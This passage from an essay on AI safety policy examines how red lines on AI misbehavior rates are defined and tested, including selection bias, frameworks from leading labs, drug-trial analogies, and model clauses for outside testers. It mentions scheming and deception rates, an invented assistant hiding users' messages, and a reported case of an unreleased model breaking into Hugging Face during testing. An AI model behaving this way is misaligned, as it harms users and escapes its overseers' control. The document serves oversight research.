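This is a good reply if the reachable set is realistic. If an ordinary criminal could get help with a bioweapon from every model on the market, the problem would lie with the models, not with the criterion. The World Economic Forum publication likewise calls for red lines that are hard to comply with, "well beyond simple output filters". But if the set includes prompts that nobody could find with any plausible effort, models fail because of how the set is defined. Such a line also gives no guidance, because a developer who makes a model a thousand times harder to break gets the same verdict as before. A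 regulator who would have to halt everything to enforce the line may well not enforce it.

Stating the worst-case rate at several levels of search effort shows how easily each model can be made to misbehave. Suppose the red line is a 5% misbehavior rate, and finding a configuration that exceeds it takes $100 worth of searching for model A and $100,000 for model B. Both models cross the line if effort is unlimited, but only A crosses it with a limit of $10,000. The effort limit should be higher for more severe harms, because people will work harder to cause them and fewer successes are tolerable.

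### A reward for searching less

One clear advantage of using an average instead of a worst case is that developers can't expect to lower the result by measuring less. Fewer runs make the average noisier but don't bias it downward. The highest measured rate, however, tends to fall when developers test fewer configurations. If every configuration has a true misbehavior rate of 2% and gets 100 runs, testing four configurations instead of 40 lowers the chance that at least one has a measured rate of 5% or more from 88% to 19%.

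A short search is also more likely to miss a real problem. If 1% of reachable configurations are above the line, a developer who tests ten at random will find none of them 90% of the time, even with perfect measurements.

Goldstein and Sastry describe the underlying incentive, though not in discussing worst-case limits. Employees who believe their company wants to ship a product may play down risks or avoid testing for new ones, and companies under pressure to reach the market may not test their own systems thoroughly.

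The best answer is to treat a short search as weak evidence, so that a developer who searches less can claim less. IDAIS already puts the burden of proof on developers. Under that rule, a developer who draws ten configurations at random, measures them perfectly and finds none above the line can claim only that fewer than 26% of reachable configurations are above it. With three hundred, the developer can claim that fewer than 1% are.

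Kaur calculates how strongly a clean result supports the claim that a model is harmless. The simplest case compares a model that never does harm with one that does harm in a share *h* of runs. A clean result in *n* independent runs favors the harmless model by a factor of 1/(1 − *h*)^*n*. With 100 runs, that factor is about 169 if *h* is 5%, but only 1.01 if *h* is one in 10,000. Kaur finds that a clean result is stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure when *h* is above a threshold proportional to 1/*n*. Kaur also audited eight sets of safety tests and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones.

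The burden of proof doesn't completely remove the incentive, because a developer can test 300 easy configurations and leave out the hard ones. So someone other than the developer has to choose the configurations or do some of the searching. Goldstein and Sastry suggest bounties for outsiders who find the worst risks, legal protection for good-faith researchers, and an independent body to oversee the testing. They warn that confidentiality agreements could keep outside testers from speaking up.

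A worst-case limit also gives developers a useful incentive to make dangerous configurations impossible, for example by capping the temperature or withholding a tool. This can lower the true worst-case rate, but it barely changes the average if hardly anyone uses those configurations.

### Selection bias as a safety margin

Someone might accept that selection bias makes models look worse than they are and still see no need to correct the highest measured rate, because with dangerous technology it is better to overestimate the risk than to underestimate it. This is a hypothetical argument, not a published position, but it has some appeal.

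One problem with treating the bias as a safety margin is that its size doesn't depend on how dangerous the misbehavior is. It depends on how many configurations testers try and how often they run each one, so it is the same for a rude email as for help with a pathogen. More careful testing, with more runs per configuration, even reduces the margin.

The margin also tends to be largest when it is least needed. In the earlier examples, it averaged 3.5 points when all 40 configurations were equally safe, but only 1.5 points when one had a true rate of 8%.

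The highest measured rate also doesn't reliably err toward caution, because the search shortfall can outweigh the bias. In the earlier example, testers tried 40 configurations with true rates of 2% and missed one at 20%. A 5% line would often halt the model because one of the 2% configurations measured above 5% by chance. A retest of that configuration would then show about 2%, the alarm would look false, and the model would go back into use with its worst configuration undiscovered.

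An openly stated margin can provide the same caution with far fewer false alarms. Suppose the rule is to retest the worst configuration found and halt if it fails in 30 or more of 1,000 new runs. That sets the threshold at 3%, two points below the 5% line. A configuration with a true failure rate of 5% would trigger a halt 99.9% of the time, and one with a true rate of 2% would do so about 2% of the time. If testers instead acted on any rate of 5% or more in the original search, a search of 40 configurations with true rates of 2% would trigger a halt 88% of the time.

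People can also debate a stated margin and adjust it to the harm. Goldstein and Sastry propose basing a safety margin for capabilities on how much later improvements, such as fine-tuning, typically add. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* points out that nuclear regulators quantify the remaining risk through explicit uncertainty analysis instead of relying on point estimates. Using a headline number with an unmeasured bias is nearly the opposite of that practice.

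### Acting before a retest

The case for leaving the number uncorrected is strongest when a retest would take weeks and the harm would be irreversible. A halt can end if the retest comes back clean, but nobody can undo the release of a pathogen. Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, cites "potentially irreversible damages" in supporting the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Applying that concern to unconfirmed test results is a further step, which the hypothetical calculation below examines.

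Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, with a true misbehavior rate of 8% in one configuration and 2% in 39 others. The remaining models are safe, with a rate of 2% in all 40 configurations. If testers run each configuration 100 times, 74% of the dangerous models and 15% of the safe ones will have a highest measured rate of 7% or more. Such a result therefore raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 35%. Halting is then worthwhile if the harm a dangerous model would do before the retest is more than about three times the loss from halting, as it easily could be if that harm is an irreversible catastrophe.

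This justifies acting on an unconfirmed result, but not ignoring how the testers got it. If they had searched 400 configurations, at most one of which had a true rate of 8%, then 80% of safe models would still produce a highest measured rate of 7% or more. Such a result would therefore raise the probability that the model is unsafe only from 10% to 11.5%. Whoever decides on the halt needs to know how many configurations the testers searched, which an uncorrected rate doesn't show.

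Halts also have drawbacks that people arguing for caution can overlook. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), one researcher at a leading AI company worried that a fixed threshold could block progress over something that turns out to be "not that big of a deal". Another participant preferred mandatory reporting and monitoring to hard red lines. For less severe harms, an unconfirmed high result could trigger a report to the regulator and an immediate retest while the model stays in use. For irreversible harms, a halt until the retest is finished gives the developer a good reason to finish it quickly, and the developer usually controls the model and the computing power needed to do so.

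## How existing thresholds word the quantity

A rule for halting a model has to specify which test result triggers the halt. For misbehavior, the rule needs a rate, a set of configurations and a way to confirm a high result. None of the leading developers' current frameworks appears to contain all three, and neither does the EU's code of practice or the Global Call for AI Red Lines. xAI came closest, with two numerical limits on behavior, but has since removed both.

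The wording also matters outside the companies because lawmakers use these frameworks as a source and point of reference, as *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out.

### The current texts

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, its fifth version since February. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). But in September it was still applying the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skill to its Astra model (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). A Google DeepMind (2025) post describes that company's framework and now also covers version 3.1, from April 2026. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is in its second version. xAI replaced its December framework (xAI, 2025) with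 a new one in June 2026 (xAI, 2026).

| Text | What it limits | Number for misbehavior | Configurations for misbehavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Risk tiers that each developer defines, based on capabilities and optionally propensities | None | Left to the developer, within general testing standards |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Capability or usage, followed by a "strong argument" for safety | None | None listed |
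| OpenAI, April 2025 | Capability, followed by evidence that safeguards work | None | "Novel settings" |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Capability levels | None in the levels | None in the levels |
| Meta, version 2 | Contribution to catastrophic scenarios, with intended behavior in a separate document | No pass mark for following that document | "Different settings", including agentic ones |
| xAI, December 2025 | Dishonesty, and answers to restricted questions | Below 1 in 2, and below 1 in 20 | Two test sets, with no settings listed |
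| xAI, June 2026 | Risk tiers with a safety margin | None | None listed |
| Global Call | Prohibited uses and behaviors | None | "Any circumstances" |

### The limits that xAI removed

Under its December 2025 framework, xAI would deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate was below one in two on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The model also had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, which matches the 5% line in the invented report.

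The June 2026 framework contains neither limit and doesn't mention MASK. xAI still lists a tendency to deceive users among the behaviors it measures, but no stated rate would block a release. The company compares each risk with its risk tiers, adds a safety margin, and makes "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". These terms come largely from the EU code, which may explain part of the change.

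The MASK limit was never strict. *The MASK Benchmark*, a summary by the benchmark's creators, reports that models lied under pressure in 20% to 60% of cases, and most of that range was within the limit. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post about an earlier version of the framework with the same limit, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment.

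Still, the old limits left out important details. For example, xAI didn't specify whether to test its models with the system prompt it uses to tell them not to deceive users. MASK found that an instruction to be honest improved honesty by about 12%. If that means percentage points, a model that lies in 55% of cases without the instruction would lie in 43% with it, and would pass the test only with the instruction.

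Both limits also applied to averages, which can hide consistent failures. For example, a model that always answers four of 100 restricted questions and refuses the others would pass because its average rate is 4%.

xAI also did not specify whether the limits applied to the measured rate or the true one. Scale AI ranks models on MASK using a private set of 500 examples. If a model gives one independent answer to each and its true dishonesty rate is exactly 50%, it will score below 50% about 48% of the time. For the test to show at the 5% error level that the true rate is below 50%, the model could lie in at most 231 cases (46.2%). Scale AI accounts for this noise by ranking one model above another only if their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.

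### Numbers for capabilities and words for behavior

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* found that existing thresholds were mostly qualitative or based on capabilities, and the current texts fit that description. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 company policies, some since replaced, and also lists capability thresholds as a common element.

Anthropic uses numbers for one capability, automated AI research. That threshold is met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Its misalignment threshold has no numbers and covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are capable enough for serious sabotage to be plausible.

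Once a system reaches that threshold, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that the system will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe irreversibly more likely. Evidence that the model lacks a propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users can be part of the argument, but the policy sets no maximum rate for such behavior. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. It promises to publish regular reports on its own models' capabilities, propensities and overall risk.

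Anthropic says it needs this flexibility because it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It acknowledges the drawback that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment looks like. A case-by-case argument can include evidence that a fixed rate would miss, but it also makes it easier to accept a model that a stricter assessor would reject.

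In OpenAI's framework, misbehavior matters mainly after a model has reached a high level of capability. The developer can then argue that the model is safe by showing, among other things, "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming. This standard is hard to apply without a specified number of runs. A model that schemes in 0.1% of runs will produce about one case in 1,000 runs and about 100 in 100,000, even though its tendency to scheme is the same in both tests.

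Checks on behavior that depend on a model's capability can also fail because developers misjudge that capability. Constantin reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI's new monitoring wasn't running on that model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated the model's capabilities.

Meta keeps its rules on behavior separate from its risk thresholds. It plans to publish a document describing how its models should behave, including being honest and accepting being shut down. It will then test how well each model follows the document and publish the results. This could give outsiders misbehavior rates, but Meta doesn't specify a rate at which a model would fail.

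The EU code gives companies more room to set a propensity red line than their frameworks use. It requires risk tiers to be measurable and based on capabilities, and allows developers to add propensities. A signatory could therefore adopt a 5% limit on some misbehavior, but doesn't have to. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit the code and California law. The framework has risk tiers for loss of control as well as for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

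The Global Call is the only one of these texts that applies to behavior in all circumstances. Its purpose is to get governments to agree on the red lines, so the lack of test procedures isn't surprising. A government that copied its wording into law would still need to choose a rate and a reachable set.

### Configurations and the effort to reach them

The frameworks specify configurations in much more detail for capabilities. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available scaffolds. If it plans to release the model's weights, it may also fine-tune the model, because attackers could do so. OpenAI aims to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, which is close to defining a reachable set.

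OpenAI treats its test result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better scaffold. Meta also tests with "maximum elicitation", using the scaffolding and tools available for the planned deployment, but describes the result as the upper bound of risk. OpenAI's description is safer, because no search is certain to find the best setup. For a misbehavior rate, however, neither description would be reliable, because selection bias raises the estimate, an incomplete search lowers it, and either error can be larger.

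Anthropic is the most specific about who might misuse a model. For known chemical and biological weapons, the developer's safety argument has to cover individuals and relatively small teams. For novel weapons, it also has to cover well-resourced groups, such as a program with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. Even these groups should be "unlikely to reliably jailbreak" the model. Anthropic describes the groups and roughly how much effort they could make, but "reliably" could mean one success in two attempts or one in 20.

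Anthropic also has a target for the quality of its search. As part of its plans for highly automated AI research, it wants its internal testers to be better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. Comparing the two groups can show that the internal testers are missing jailbreaks, which more runs of the same configurations would not show.

### Confirming a high result

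None of the company frameworks describes a retest to confirm the highest of many misbehavior rates. The closest procedure is OpenAI's two-stage test of capabilities. OpenAI first runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds" fixed in advance. If the results are unclear, an internal advisory group can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. The final decision depends on all the evidence, including how sound the test methods were.

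This works well for a capability, because an expert can check whether an apparent success is real, but less well for a rate. An expert could confirm that all seven failures in the invented report were genuine, but only new runs could show whether selection inflated the 7%. xAI likewise uses expert red-teaming to validate test results but does not specify new runs.

Standards for testing capabilities can be misleading when applied to behavior. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) listed the lack of "best-of-N" in some of its tests as a shortcoming. This technique makes several attempts and keeps the best one. The criticism is fair for a capability test, since a user can also try several times. But in a test of misbehavior, keeping the worst of several attempts would measure how often the model misbehaves at least once in those attempts, rather than how often it misbehaves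 per attempt.

Meta's reports are supposed to describe how testers elicited behavior, how much time and money they spent, and what access they had. These details would help readers judge a high result. If the reports also gave the number of configurations and runs, readers could estimate the selection bias.

### A drug guideline that names the maximum

For two decades, drug regulators have used a criterion based on a worst case. E14 is a 2005 guideline from the ICH, the body through which regulators and drug companies agree on testing standards. It concerns the QT interval, which is roughly the time the heart's lower chambers take to activate and recover electrically with each beat. Some drugs lengthen this interval, which can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. That rhythm usually occurs too rarely to be counted in a trial, so researchers measure the change in the interval instead.

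In a "thorough QT study", volunteers receive the drug or a placebo, and researchers record their heartbeats at set times after the dose. The time-matched mean effect is the difference, at each time, between the average change in the QT interval on the drug and the average change on the placebo, after correcting for heart rate. The study counts as negative, meaning reassuring, if the upper bound of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for the largest time-matched mean effect is below 10 milliseconds.

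The maximum here is over time points, and the effect at each time point is an average over volunteers. A time point so defined corresponds to a configuration, and a volunteer to a run. The largest mean effect is not the effect on the most sensitive volunteer, just as the worst-case rate is not the result of the worst run. Researchers report unusually long intervals in individual volunteers separately.

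The usual analysis calculates an upper bound at every time point and requires all of them to be below 10 milliseconds. Because every bound must pass, as in the clearing test for AI models, the analysis needs no correction for the number of time points.

The largest measured effect is biased upward for the same reason the highest measured misbehavior rate is. Suppose there are ten time points, each with a standard error of 2 milliseconds, and the drug has no effect. If the errors were independent, the largest measured effect would average about 3.1 milliseconds. But the same volunteers supply the data at every time point, so the errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the average would be about 2.2 milliseconds.

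This bias makes it harder for safe drugs to pass the test, but no easier for dangerous ones. If the errors are independent, a drug that lengthens the interval by 5 milliseconds at only one of the ten time points would pass about 80% of the time. One that does so at all ten would pass only about 11% of the time, although its largest true effect is the same. Statisticians have criticized the usual analysis as too conservative, and *New Confidence Bounds for QT Studies* (Boos, Hoffman, Kringle and Zhang, 2007) proposed alternative bounds for the largest effect.

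Since 2015, the ICH has also accepted an analysis that models how the effect changes with the drug's concentration in the blood. Researchers can then bound the predicted effect at a high concentration instead of picking the largest of several noisy averages. This uses the data more efficiently, but the result depends on whether the model is right.

E14 also sets its test threshold higher than the level of concern. Regulators worry about mean effects above roughly 5 milliseconds, and the guideline treats ruling out an effect of 10 milliseconds as reasonable assurance that the true effect is no larger than about 5. The strength of that assurance depends on the size of the study. A drug with a true effect of 7 milliseconds at one time point and none at the others passes about 44% of the time if the standard error is 2 milliseconds, but 91% of the time if it is 1. A more precise study can therefore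 be more likely to pass a drug whose effect is above the level of concern.

Researchers normally include a second drug known to lengthen the interval, to check that the study could have detected an effect. An AI judge that misses most misbehavior would fail an equivalent check. If the study can't rule out a 10-millisecond effect, it counts as positive, even if the data don't prove that the effect is that large. A positive result usually means researchers have to monitor patients' hearts more closely in later trials. It doesn't ban the drug or show that the drug causes dangerous heart rhythms.

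E14 resembles AI testing only to a limited extent because it uses few time points, which researchers list in advance. They can test every one, and they choose times that cover the period when the drug's concentration is likely to peak. The effect usually changes gradually, so it is unlikely to be much worse between two measurements than at either of them. A language model has far too many configurations to test them all, and a small change in wording can sharply raise the misbehavior rate, as it did for Phi-4. An attacker can also search for the worst configuration and use it repeatedly, whereas a drug's effect peaks and declines on its own.

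## How to write the criterion

E14 specifies a maximum, but only for one measurement of the heart. The ICH also has a general guideline on defining the estimand, the quantity that a drug trial should estimate. The FDA published the US edition as *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). Under this guideline, researchers first settle the trial's objective, then define the estimand, then choose an estimator. They shouldn't let the available data or methods determine what they estimate.

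*Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) uses "target substitution" to mean replacing a difficult question with one that is easier to compute. Someone who wants to limit the worst-case rate but writes a rule about the highest rate in a test report has made this substitution, perhaps without noticing.

### Defining the quantity

The FDA guideline builds an estimand from a few attributes, and each has a counterpart for misbehavior. The examples in the table are invented.

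| In a drug trial | For a misbehavior rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment and its alternative | The system version | Version 2.1 of an office assistant, with its standard filters |
| The variable recorded for each patient | The behavior and its severity | Hiding a message that the user needs for a decision |
| One patient | One run | Sorting one day's messages |
| The target population | The reachable set | Anything a company with a developer account could set up for $10,000 |
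| A summary over the population | A maximum, quantile or average | The highest rate in any of those configurations |

Averaging the runs within each configuration gives one misbehavior rate per configuration, and the rule must then specify whether it limits the maximum, a quantile or the average of those rates. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly recommend that jailbreak tests define success criteria, a distribution of harmful goals, the conditions attackers work under, and a way of combining many attempts into one result.

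The FDA guideline also covers what it calls intercurrent events, such as a patient stopping the drug or taking another one. In AI tests, a crash can be an intercurrent event. Suppose an assistant hides a message in 45 of 1,000 runs, and another 150 runs crash before it has hidden anything. If testers count only what happened before each crash, the rate is 4.5%. If they estimate the rate without crashes, assuming the crashed runs would have gone like the others, it is 45 out of 850, or 5.3%. If they count every crash as a failure, it is 19.5%. With a red line at 5%, the assistant stays under the line by the first method and crosses it by the other two. The guideline allows all three approaches but recommends that researchers choose one before the trial.

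Runs in which the model suspects a test are harder to handle. Testers might want to know how often the model would misbehave if it never suspected one. Dropping the runs that mention testing doesn't measure this, because the remaining runs may differ in other ways. The guideline warns against the same mistake in analyzing only the patients who happened to stay on a drug. It is safer to count every run and separately report how many mention testing.

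*Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) criticizes E9(R1) for sometimes mixing the estimand (the quantity to be estimated) with the estimator (the method of estimating it). A red line makes the same mistake if it includes the search budget in its definition of the rate, and a developer could then lower the rate by searching less. The rule should therefore specify the testing procedure in a separate part.

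### Fixing the procedure

The safety chapter of the EU code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), offers a starting point for specifying who searches for misbehavior and with what budget. Testers must be at least as skilled as the relevant misusers at drawing out a model's behavior, and their tests must match the model's expected use, for example by giving it equivalent tools. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests and generally requires independent outside evaluators. It also requires enough computing power for reruns, but doesn't specify which results need to be rerun. The European Commission describes the code as voluntary.

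*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a test in which testers stand in for novice attackers. The testers get at least the same access to the model as those attackers, along with the internet, other AI models and a cash budget. They may also pick whichever harmful requests prove easiest, which makes the test more demanding for the developer.

**When to stop.** A search can use a flexible stopping rule. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. *Knowing When to Stop*, a paper on the method, reports that the method cut 57% to 97% of the planned trials in one evaluation. A retest with a fixed threshold, however, needs a fixed number of runs. Suppose testers plan 1,000 runs but check after every 100, and declare a crossing as soon as the measured rate reaches 6.3%.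 A configuration with a true rate of exactly 5% would fail the first check alone 23% of the time.

Kaur points out that developers can calculate the necessary sample before testing. To keep the chance of wrongly clearing a configuration below 5%, testers need 59 runs without a failure if the red line is a 5% failure rate, 299 if it is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. Testing 40 configurations against the 0.1% line takes about 120,000 runs, and a single failure would prevent clearance. A developer that can't afford that many runs should know before testing that it won't be able to claim its system stays below that line.

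Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and jailbreak method. For a red line, that means having people check the judge's decisions in the retested configuration.

The rule also needs an error level for each claim and an instruction for what to do while a high result is unconfirmed. Without that instruction, the developer can carry on as normal while it arranges a retest.

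### A published precedent

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer can write much of this down in advance. The researchers, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, tested whether a model helps non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some of the 527 usable participants had the model, and the others had only ordinary internet access. Experts rated the plans without knowing which group had written them.

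The main criterion required the model to improve a rating by a statistically significant amount, after a Bonferroni correction, and by at least 10% of the rating scale. Both conditions had to hold for plans participants wrote from scratch and for plans they revised. Only the radiological results met this criterion. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters and tested again, and the new version no longer exceeded the thresholds.

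This study measured a capability, but separating preliminary signals from confirmed findings, as it does, also works for propensities. Its criterion is much better for showing that a red line has been crossed than for showing safety. A domain without a significant improvement doesn't meet the criterion, but the improvement could still be 10% or more.

### Three model clauses

The three clauses below are new proposals. They draw on the FDA guideline for defining the quantity, on Gupta and colleagues for setting thresholds in advance and separating signals from findings, and on the EU code for using outside testers. All three clauses use the 5% line and the invented office assistant.

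The crossing clause limits the worst-case rate:

> Version 2.1 must not hide needed messages in more than 5% of runs in any configuration that a company with a developer account could set up for $10,000 or less. The version has crossed this line if outside testers choose such a configuration, run it 1,000 more times and confirm at least 70 failures. They may retest up to ten configurations per version. If the version crosses the line, the developer suspends it within 24 hours.

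The clearing clause covers a fixed list:

> The developer may release version 2.1 only if the version hides needed messages in at most 38 of 1,000 new runs in each of the 40 configurations on list A. An independent body registers the list before testing and keeps it from the developer until the version is final. Each version gets one attempt. The developer may describe a pass only as clearing list A.

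The alarm clause uses the highest measured rate:

> Before version 2.1 is released, outside testers run at least 300 configurations of it 100 times each. If any configuration hides needed messages in eight or more runs, the developer makes it unavailable within two days and arranges 1,000 new runs of it within ten. The developer may restore it only if it hides needed messages in at most 38 of the new runs. Nobody may present the original result as the version's misbehavior rate.

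The crossing clause commits its author to acting on configurations that nobody has thought of yet, as long as they cost no more than $10,000 to set up. It also requires the people who suspect a problem to prove it. If no reachable configuration is above the line and the testers identify failures correctly, ten retests have a combined chance of at most 5% of causing a false halt. But a configuration with a true rate of 6% would reach 70 failures only about one time in ten, so a model that is slightly over the line could easily stay in use.

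The clearing clause puts the burden of proof on the developer, and whoever writes it has to accept that some safe models will fail. The independent body has to defend its list of configurations, because the usefulness of a clearance depends on which configurations it covers.

An author who adopts the alarm clause agrees to act on a number known to be too high. If all 300 configurations of a safe model have a true rate of 2%, 24% of searches will still set off the alarm. The threshold of eight failures also misses a configuration with a true rate of 8% about 45% of the time. Lowering the threshold to six would cut that to 18%, but 99% of searches of the safe model would then set off the alarm. A low threshold makes sense only if losing a configuration for ten days does little harm.

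### One campaign, three decisions

Suppose outside testers search 300 configurations, with 100 runs each. The worst result comes from a configuration in which the assistant is allowed to archive messages without asking. The assistant hides a needed message in nine of the 100 runs, or 9%. In 1,000 new runs of the same configuration, it does so in 46, or 4.6%.

The testers also run each of list A's 40 configurations 1,000 times. The archiving configuration isn't on this list. The assistant fails between 8 and 36 times in 39 of the configurations, and 43 times in the remaining one, which tells it to keep the inbox short.

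| Clause | Result that counts | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 46 failures in the retest, with 70 needed for a crossing | Release |
| Clearing | 43 failures in the short-inbox configuration, with 38 allowed | No release |
| Alarm | 9 failures in the search, then 46 in the retest, with 38 allowed | Release without automatic archiving |

The decisions differ because the evidence is unclear and each clause handles doubt differently. The retest puts the archiving configuration's true rate between roughly 3% and 6%, so it could be on either side of the line. Under the crossing clause, the model stays available until someone proves a violation, whereas the alarm clause withdraws only the suspicious configuration until the developer shows that its rate is below the line.

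Under the clearing clause, 43 failures block the release even though they don't prove a crossing. Withdrawing the short-inbox configuration wouldn't be enough to clear the rest of the list. Choosing the remaining configurations by their results would lower the limit for each from 38 failures to 29, and at least one of them had 36.

Errors by the judge could still change the verdict under the crossing clause. The count would rise from 46 to 70 if the judge had missed 24 failures among the 954 runs it passed, or about 2.5% of them. The FDA guideline calls this kind of calculation a tipping point analysis. To rule out that many missed failures with 95% confidence, people would need to read about 120 of the passed runs, chosen at random, and find no failures.

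For severe misbehavior, the clauses probably work best together. The clearing clause would control release, the crossing clause would control suspension afterward, and the alarm clause would apply while testers check a high result. In this campaign, together they would block the release. For mild misbehavior, the crossing and alarm clauses may be enough, since wrongly blocking a release could do more harm than a few extra failures.

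### What to register before testing

Before the search starts, the testers should register everything that could change whether the same data pass or fail. That includes the system version, the definition of misbehavior, the treatment of crashed runs, the reachable set, the line, the error levels, the size and threshold of the retest, the judge, the minimum search and the interim measures. An independent body can hold the plan, because publishing the list of configurations in advance would let the developer train the model to behave well in exactly those.

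Testers don't need to specify their search tactics in advance. They may invent prompts as they go, follow hunches and change methods halfway, because the final count comes only from a retest on new tasks. Before the retest, they have to write down the exact configuration and how they will draw the new tasks. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends a pilot study and reporting negative results as well as positive ones. In a red-line test, pilot runs count as part of the search, so testers must leave them out of the retest.

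Testers can also wait until they have seen the results to decide how to analyze whether the archiving tool or the prompt caused the failures, provided that they label the analysis as such. The nonbinding FDA guideline recommends that reports state whether researchers planned each analysis in advance, added it while the trial was still blinded, or added it afterward. It also warns that changing the estimand during a trial can damage the trial's credibility, and says that such a change should usually go through a formal amendment.

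### Configurations found later

Suppose the developer releases the assistant under the crossing clause, and three months later a customer publishes a prompt that makes it hide messages. The prompt costs nothing to copy, so it is in the reachable set. Outside testers retest the assistant with that prompt and find 83 failures in 1,000 new runs, and the developer suspends the model. Nobody has to amend the rule, because the clause defines the set by who can act and at what cost. This uses one of the ten retests allowed. The outside testers should choose what to retest, since a developer could use up the allowance on harmless configurations.

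The clearing clause doesn't cover this discovery. If the model had passed the test on list A, that result would still be accurate, but customers could easily assume it covers the new prompt too. The clause therefore needs an update rule. For example, the independent body could add each confirmed discovery to a new list within 30 days, and the clearance could lapse unless the model passes a test on the addition.

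Changing the list makes results harder to compare over time. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) argues that when a new version of a benchmark replaces an old one, researchers need a way to put both on a common scale. Testers could run each new model on both the old and new lists. If its highest rate rises only on the new list, the rise may be due to a harder list rather than a worse model.

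### A minimum search

A search below the minimum size doesn't count as a test, so a developer can't pass just by searching less. The alarm clause sets the minimum at 300 configurations. If testers draw these at random and 1% of reachable configurations have a true misbehavior rate of 8%, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of that 1%. But 100 runs of such a configuration often aren't enough to reveal its high rate, so the chance that at least one sets off the alarm is only about 81%.

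Since 300 easy configurations would also meet the minimum, some of the budget should go to outsiders who adapt their prompts to the results, with the same $10,000 as the companies in the crossing clause. The independent body could also test the searchers by secretly giving them a version of the model trained to misbehave in one reachable configuration. If they miss it, their failure to find problems in the real model is only weak evidence that it has none. For the same reason, QT studies include a drug known to lengthen the QT interval.

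Developers would still have a reason to stop searching at the minimum. Under the alarm clause, a search of 3,000 configurations with true rates of 2% would set off an alarm 94% of the time, compared with 24% for 300. Raising the threshold for the larger search from eight failures to ten would lower its alarm rate to about 10%. Under the crossing clause, extra searching can uncover a real problem that the developer would rather not find, though it doesn't increase the risk of a false halt. Developers' incentive to stop early is a reason to let outsiders keep searching after release.

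### What to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, has 28 criteria in six categories. According to Gupta and colleagues, its creators found that no model report met the standard. A report on a propensity red line could be shorter, but readers would need at least:

- the system version, the test dates, and the tools and software around the model
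- the definitions of misbehavior and of a run, and the treatment of crashed runs
- the reachable set or the list, with reasons for leaving configurations out
- who searched, with what access, time and money
- the number of configurations tried and the runs of each, including pilots and abandoned attempts
- all the measured rates, not only the highest
- the number of retests, with the count and threshold for each
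- the judge's error rates in the retested configurations
- every departure from the registered plan, with its date
- the decision, who made it, and what restrictions applied in the meantime

The exact text of a working jailbreak should usually go to the developer and the regulator instead of into the public report. Publishing it would give the jailbreak to people who could never have found it themselves.
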